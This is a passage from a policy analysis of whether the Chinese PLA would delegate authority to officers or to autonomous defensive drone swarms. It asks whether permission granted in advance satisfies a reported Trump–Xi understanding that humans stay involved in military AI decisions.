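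Many foreign analysts doubt that the PLA will delegate even to its officers. According to DroneXL, a Communist Party committee in each unit supervises important decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, the officer who represents the Party. In *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) warn that the two may disagree in combat and that the arrangement could limit initiative and rapid response. They also expect the PLA to have serious trouble with targets it has not planned for, and an approaching swarm is such a target.

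RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) says that some PLA researchers recommend mission command because future war will demand so much of decision-makers, but that this approach conflicts with Beijing's preference for centralised political control.

Shi and Zhao present delegation as part of central control. Their "dynamic authorization" assumes centralised, unified command, and superiors decide how far it may go. The battlefield-execution articles take a similar position. Tang points out that PLA Daily still leaves frontline commanders to choose how to carry out a task, although one might have expected it to emphasise approval from above after the purges. It limits this freedom to defined wartime matters.

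This answer is reasonable for minor decisions, and the example of the air-defence regiment supports it, since the regiment's own Party committee decided to give the sergeants their new authority. It is less convincing for the use of weapons, because shooting at an aircraft without asking could carry a great deal of political risk, unlike packing up a launcher. Officers made cautious by the purges may also leave such authority unused, which regulations can do little to change.

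Party control may even favor delegating authority to a defensive swarm in advance. A commander and a commissar might quarrel during an attack, but they can agree on the swarm's limits the day before, and the Party committee can examine those limits in writing. The Party may trust software to stay within the approved limits even if it distrusts an officer's loyalty. *The PLA and Mission Command* predicts that PLA leaders, commissars and soldiers will depend increasingly on automated decision-making as they follow centrally directed orders, and says this would make them vulnerable to enemy interference and cyberattack.

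The Party's wish for control is therefore a good reason to doubt that PLA officers will gain much freedom, but it gives little reason to expect a person to approve each interception. The PLA could limit its officers' discretion and launch swarms under centrally set rules. The commander and the commissar would still have to agree on who may recall the swarm when the helicopter appears, and they would have very little time to do it.

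### Whether earlier permission counts as involvement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

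There is no text of the agreement to interpret, so the only guide is what Bessent said. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the fullest version of his remarks. He calls for human involvement in any military decision by "SI" (superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI) and says it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

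"Any military decision" probably does not include the choice to ram one drone and not its neighbour. If it did, permission given beforehand would not be enough, because no person takes part in that choice. The same reading would also rule out weapons that the United States has used for decades, such as the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each burst. It seems unlikely that Xi asked for Phalanx to be switched off or that Trump agreed to it.

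The ban on autonomy for "major military actions" is easier to accept. A clash between cheap drones over open water hardly seems major, so a defensive swarm could probably operate without supervision. But Yang and Gao argued in 2021 that acting against uncrewed systems can easily escalate a war. Two governments might not recognize an interception as a major action until it had started a larger conflict. The term "SI" leaves another gap, because no one would consider the program that steers an interceptor a superintelligence.

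Under the looser reading, whether earlier permission should count as involvement depends mostly on how much the person knew when giving it. The commander at the fuel depot has seen the swarm on radar, sets limits for this attack and can try to recall the interceptors for the next ten minutes. The commander is therefore involved in the ordinary sense, even without choosing any of the targets. A general who signs a standing order in January, allowing swarms to attack anything small and slow near any base until the war ends, is involved only in setting policy and may no longer be in office when a swarm acts on the order in June.

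The problem would be most acute if Shi and Zhao's mechanism were applied to machines. Under the mechanism, a unit's authority widens automatically by rule, without anyone giving permission at that moment. An officer in charge of the unit still decides whether to use the new authority, but if a swarm took the officer's place, a sensor reading could both grant the permission and trigger the attack, and the last human decision might be months old. Shi and Zhao did not propose this, and a government could rule it out by requiring a person to order each launch.

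It would be hard for the other side to check compliance with such a rule, because an inspector would need the swarm's software and launch records, which neither military is likely to hand over.
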